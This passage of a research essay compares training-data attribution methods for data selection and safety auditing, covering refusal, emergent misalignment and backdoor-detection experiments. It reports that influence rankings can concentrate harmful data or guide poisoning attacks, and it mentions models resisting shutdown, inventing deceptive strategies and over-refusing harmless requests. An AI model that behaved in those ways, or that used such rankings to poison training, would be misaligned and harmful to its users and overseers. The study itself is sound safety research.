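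Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether changing high-scoring examples has the effect that their scores predict. They studied why four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They scored the fine-tuning data, took the 2.5 per cent at each end of the ranking, and retrained after deleting those examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers. Each model's runs all used the same data order. Deletion and extra weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers had a much larger and more consistent effect, and it worked better on examples chosen by influence than on random ones.

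They repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and training on the unmodified data gave 0.841.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Scored as strengthening refusal | Scored as weakening refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
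| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Upweighting the examples that supposedly strengthen refusal lowered the score, and upweighting those that supposedly weaken refusal raised it. These differences are small and may be noise, but an auditor who blamed the examples in the second column would have had the sign of their effect wrong in this test. Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting either influence-ranked group.

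If removing a whole group of high-scoring examples does no more than removing random ones, there is little basis for saying that any one of them caused the behaviour. The scores may be wrong, or the rest of the data may have taught the same thing. Successful rewriting doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour either, because the rewritten answers are new data that the model learns from. It does show that influence scores can help developers find examples where an edit would have a large effect, which is useful for repairing a model. As a side effect, though, rewriting the examples in the first column to refuse cut the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252.

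A claim about a specific example is most plausible when the training set is small or the output contains something rare, such as a memorised phrase. Even then, a stable ranking like f-INE's only helps the auditor choose which examples to test. The auditor still has to replay the training run without the example, or show that the fault is much more common in models trained with it.

### A claim that nothing in the data was responsible

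The claim that a model's behaviour did not come from its training data is nearly always false if taken literally, since a language model learns almost everything from data. People usually mean that no document taught the behaviour directly. For example, a developer may say that a model solved a test problem whose answer was not in its training data, or a safety researcher may suspect that a model worked out a deceptive strategy that no training document described.

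An auditor might search for a source, find none in the shortlist and conclude that none exists. The strength of this evidence depends on recall, the chance that the shortlist would have contained the source if it existed. Suppose that before the search there is a 50% chance that one document taught the behaviour and a 50% chance that none did.

| Recall of the shortlist | Chance that a source exists, after finding none |
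|---|---|
| 24% | 43% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The 24 per cent is the share of harmful examples that *LESS* ranked in its top 250 in Li and colleagues' experiment. That ranking was excellent for finding suspect examples, but an empty result from it would be weak evidence that there were none. The evidence would be stronger if the behaviour required many documents, because the search would have to miss all of them. But documents of the same kind tend to get similar scores, so a method that misses one may well miss the rest.

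Reading further down the list doesn't solve the problem. If the correlation between scores and true effects were 0.3, an auditor would have to read about 78 per cent of the data to find 95 per cent of the truly most influential 1 per cent. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the auditor would have to read about 6 per cent, which is 60 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

An audit that searches only part of the corpus can also miss the highest-scoring examples. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest scores follow a power law, so extreme values are rare but can be very large. For the shutdown query, the exponent they report implies that searching ten times as much data would typically find a top score three to six times as high, depending on how one defines the exponent. A partial search can therefore support the claim that the training data contained something for the model to imitate,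 but it can't rule this out.

Faithful scores would not be enough either, because two documents that each suffice to teach a behaviour both have a leave-one-out effect of zero.

The auditor can instead remove a category broad enough to include any plausible source. To test whether stories about rogue AI taught a model to resist shutdown, for example, a developer could train without any text that mentions AI. Most of the removed text would be harmless, but that doesn't matter as long as no relevant story remains. If the behaviour persists, those stories were not necessary for it, though the model may have learned it from stories about people instead. For a test problem, a simpler option is sometimes to use problems written after the training data was collected.

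### Selection that has to catch everything

Data selection also needs high recall when a few harmful examples are enough to do damage. A developer who removed the 250 examples that *LESS* ranked highest in the test by Li and colleagues would leave 190 of the 250 harmful ones in the training set. These errors would not average out, because the harm comes from the examples that remain. Jiao and colleagues' filtering tests show that the removed examples may also include refusals, which make a model safer.

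False alarms are, however, less of a problem for the developer than for an auditor who names documents. Between places 101 and 250 in that ranking, removing one harmful example means losing seven or eight harmless ones. That error rate would be unacceptable for accusations, but it is often acceptable for making training data safer. Filtering for dangerous content therefore requires the same kind of reliability as claiming that nothing harmful is there, rather than the kind required for a claim about a named example.

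The recall a filter needs depends on how many dangerous documents a model can train on without learning from them. If a corpus contains 1,000 such documents, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them leaves 50. The score of a single document can't show whether 50 is too many, so the developer has to train models on data with different numbers of dangerous documents and measure what they learn.

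## Does the difference favour capability work over safety work?

If data selection works with less accurate scores than an audit needs, developers could use attribution to choose data before investigators could rely on it to identify causes. This would favour capability work over safety work only if attribution also led to noticeably better data choices than simpler methods, developers selected data mainly for capability, and investigators lacked other ways of finding causes.

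### What people can use instead

A developer who gives up attribution still has alternatives to random data. In the DATE-LM tests, a simple quality classifier matched or beat attribution at choosing pretraining text. The developer could also filter text by its perplexity under a small model. *OPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing data during pretraining, describes this method as simple and still competitive.

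Very poor attribution scores are enough to beat random data, but beating a good classifier may take much better ones. Suppose a classifier's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the examples' true effects, which gives 40 per cent of the possible gain under the normal distribution used earlier. Attribution scores with a correlation of 0.3 would beat random data but do worse than the classifier. Combining the two in the best proportion would raise the correlation to 0.47 if their errors were independent, so attribution would add about 7 percentage points to the classifier's 40 per cent.

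Investigators have substitutes too. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models and offers a public tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens for passages from a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace* how the tool does this in about 4.5 seconds. They first sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, as in a dictionary. A single lookup for each position in the answer then finds the longest passage starting there that appears word for word in the data. The tool keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by keyword relevance.

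Liu and colleagues chose text matching because influence functions would take too much computation on trillions of tokens. They warn against interpreting a matching document as a cause of the answer. But because the search covers all the training data, it can show that a phrase never occurs there, which a shortlist of influential examples can't do.

This kind of search works poorly when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. It did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match, and the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

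Retraining gives direct evidence about causes. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt performance in code, mathematics and general knowledge more than leaving out any other dataset. A code dataset also helped with mathematics more than a mathematics dataset helped with code. This amounts to an audit of data sources, although the researchers, who work at Meta, did it to build a better model.

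Text search and retraining cannot replace attribution in every audit. To search for text, an investigator has to know which words to look for, and nobody can retrain a model once for each of ten million examples. If fine-tuning gives a model an unexpected fault, attribution can supply a shortlist of examples for the investigator to check by retraining. In data selection, by contrast, a quality classifier can largely replace attribution.

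### Selecting data for safety

Developers also select data to make models safer. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, published a method for this. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The harmful data may then share few words with the harmful behaviour, which is a problem for influence functions. For example, one fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

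Kowal and colleagues therefore changed the target. Let a(x) be the model's internal state at one layer when it reads the text x, and let v be a direction in that state that represents a concept, such as "evil". The product v · a(x) measures how active the concept is. Giving a training example z more weight changes this activity at the rate

−∇(v · a(query))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This method uses the ordinary influence formula but replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the concept's activity. It still needs queries, and the researchers used the fine-tuned model's worst answers. It estimates which training examples made those answers "evil" rather than which made their exact words likely. For the answer about revenge, it pointed to training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

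They also derived two shortcuts. Projection Difference leaves out H⁻¹ and the gradients of the parameters, and scores an example by

v · a(training answer) − v · a(model's own answer).

An example scores high if its answer expresses the concept more strongly than the model's own answer would. Vector Filter leaves out this comparison, so the model does not have to generate an answer. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

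| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

At these rates, a million examples would take Concept Influence 13.5 days and Vector Filter 16 hours. The real gap is larger, because the times for the two slower methods exclude calculating H⁻¹. Only Vector Filter is more than 20 times faster, and both shortcuts are rough approximations. The derivation replaces a large matrix with the identity and doesn't guarantee that the resulting error is small.

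In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. The researchers then ranked the training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models.

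Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Concept Influence worked better than influence functions on every dataset, and the shortcuts often did about as well as influence functions. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, which looks nothing like the behaviour it causes. The slower methods were more reliable on this kind of data, which is where an investigator most needs help.

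Kowal and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training only on the examples that scored highest. For insecure code, they report in their summary that the "evil" score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected subset. A ranking that helps a developer remove harmful data can therefore help someone else concentrate it. Matlin and colleagues similarly warn that maps of which data produced which behaviour could guide poisoning attacks.

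Half of each dataset was harmful, which makes the problem easier than it usually is. A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Harm rose with the amount of data, so part of this reduction probably comes from training on less. All these "evil" scores are also very low on a scale of 100.

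This result is hard to classify as capability or safety work, since the developer gets a safer model and needs a twentieth of the data. Other researchers select data for safety more directly. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) removes noisy examples from the human judgements that developers use to align models. It cites an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of such data is noisy. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identifies safety training examples that mainly affect something other than their intended target. It does not test removing or changing them, which it leaves to later work.

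Concept-based scores can help with audits too. Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared its internal features with those of the model before this training, identified the new ones, and ranked the training data by its influence on them. The method used no knowledge of the trigger, and its best ranking scored 0.946 out of 1 for finding the planted examples. But it required the earlier model and separate sets of clean and planted data, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

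### One target or many

Selection often takes less computation than auditing because a developer can combine many reference examples into one target. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so a single calculation scores the training data against all the reference examples. An investigator who wants separate explanations for 100 outputs needs 100 calculations. With MAGIC, the developer would use as much computation as three to five training runs, and the investigator as much as 300 to 500.

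This comparison depends on the method. If compressed gradients are stored, a later query only requires computing its own gradient and searching the store. Cheng and colleagues estimate that search time would grow with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 60 billion sequences to 600 billion would lengthen it by only about a tenth. But compression reduces accuracy, so this saving is more useful for making a shortlist than for judging one document.

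The number of queries also matters. An investigator can average over outputs that share a fault, and one serious incident may be worth a very expensive explanation. A developer may have to score the data again as the model changes, and also needs scores for candidates that never enter the training set. But the developer gets the money back if the next model is better, which an investigator usually can't expect.

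### Who gains from better scores?

More accurate scores would help both uses. To compare the two uses, suppose an auditor tests the 1 per cent of examples with the highest scores by replaying the training run without each one in turn. The table uses the same normal distribution as before, and counts an example as influential if its true effect is in the top 1 per cent.

| Correlation between scores and effects | Share of the possible selection gain | Replays for each influential example found |
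|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2 |

Going from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the selection gain by two thirds and cuts the auditor's replays by more than half. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the selection gain by less than a third but halves the replays again. The auditor therefore benefits proportionally more from each improvement. An auditor who can't retrain benefits much less, because even at 0.9 nearly half of the accusations would be wrong.

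How useful attribution is to a developer also depends on how well other data selection methods work. If a classifier already reaches an accuracy of 0.4, improving attribution from 0.3 to 0.5 makes it the better method. The next improvement in accuracy could therefore matter a good deal for capability work, even though data selection tolerates error.

Filtering for safety may need better attribution scores more than capability work does. The toxicity experiment by Zachary Coalson and others worked well only after the researchers corrected a bias in the scores and targeted small clusters of words. Matlin and colleagues report that the word clusters they chose using a model with 160 million parameters also reduced toxicity in models with up to 1 billion. However, nobody has shown that this works on a different collection of text, or that it beats a low-compute classifier of toxic words once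 the compute needed to find the clusters is included.

### What developers do

The clearest evidence of practical use is in capability work, from Meta's small language models. For MobileLLM-R1, Zhao and colleagues took about 10,000 representative examples from each data source and estimated their influence on code, mathematics and general knowledge at ten checkpoints. They then set each source's share of the training data in proportion to its average score. Independent errors mostly cancel when so many scores are averaged, so the mixture could be sensible even if the scores for single examples were poor. It gave lower perplexity than sampling the sources evenly, which is a weak baseline.

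Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler score to set the mixture for the successor, *MobileLLM-R2*. They divided a sample of the data into 64 clusters and scored each candidate by how closely its short sequences of words matched those of a target cluster. They call this an influence estimator, but it measures overlap between texts and requires no gradients. A full run took about 2,000 hours on ordinary processors, far less computation than training even one small model. They did not train a separate quality classifier, but they kept the filters other developers had already applied and built some further filters from influence scores.

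The finished model has 2.5 billion parameters and solved 30.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. That was 15.3 percentage points more than the best of the comparison models, which had up to 7.3 billion parameters. The lead comes from the whole recipe, including synthetic data and extensive later training, so it does not measure how much influence scores contributed. Still, the change of method suggests that data selection can omit much of what makes attribution compute-intensive.

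There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google chooses the training data for its leading models with attribution scores. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) identifies the amount of computation needed to calculate influence as the main obstacle to using it at scale. But companies treat data selection as a trade secret, so they might use attribution without disclosing it.

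Developers publish more about how they investigate their models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic lists the methods its researchers used repeatedly to explain the model's behaviour. They looked for recognisable concepts in its internal states, mapped the connections between them, trained a model to describe those states in words, and had Claude write in roles other than the assistant. None of these methods traces a behaviour to training data.

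Anthropic does blame training data in one case. Some earlier Claude models recalled instructions from Jones Foods, a company researchers had invented for an experiment. Anthropic believes this happened because those models had trained on transcripts released with the research. The invented name made the source easy to recognise without attribution scores. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins relied on word counts, comparisons of outputs and text search.

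Grosse and colleagues showed in 2023 that a leading laboratory could run influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter model, but there is no public evidence that any such laboratory now routinely uses attribution scores in audits. OLMoTrace, the publicly available audit tool, matches text rather than computing attribution scores. Attribution researchers are also cautious about stronger claims. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which studies image generators, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

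### Access to the data

Capability work may get a bigger head start from developers' ownership of the training data than from its own tolerance of error. A developer can score its own data without anyone's permission. An outside auditor needs the developer to share data that may contain trade secrets, licensed works, personal information and evidence for copyright claims. Cheng and colleagues expected most companies to keep attribution for internal use and thought it highly unlikely that governments would make them open it to the public. This difference in access is a strong reason to expect capability uses to come first, and more reliable scores would not weaken it.

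Even if attribution helps capability work first, it may help safety work more. Without it, a developer could select data with a classifier and might notice little difference. An investigator with access to the data, looking for the cause of an unexpected fault, would lose the shortlist of training examples to test and might need several times as many retraining runs.
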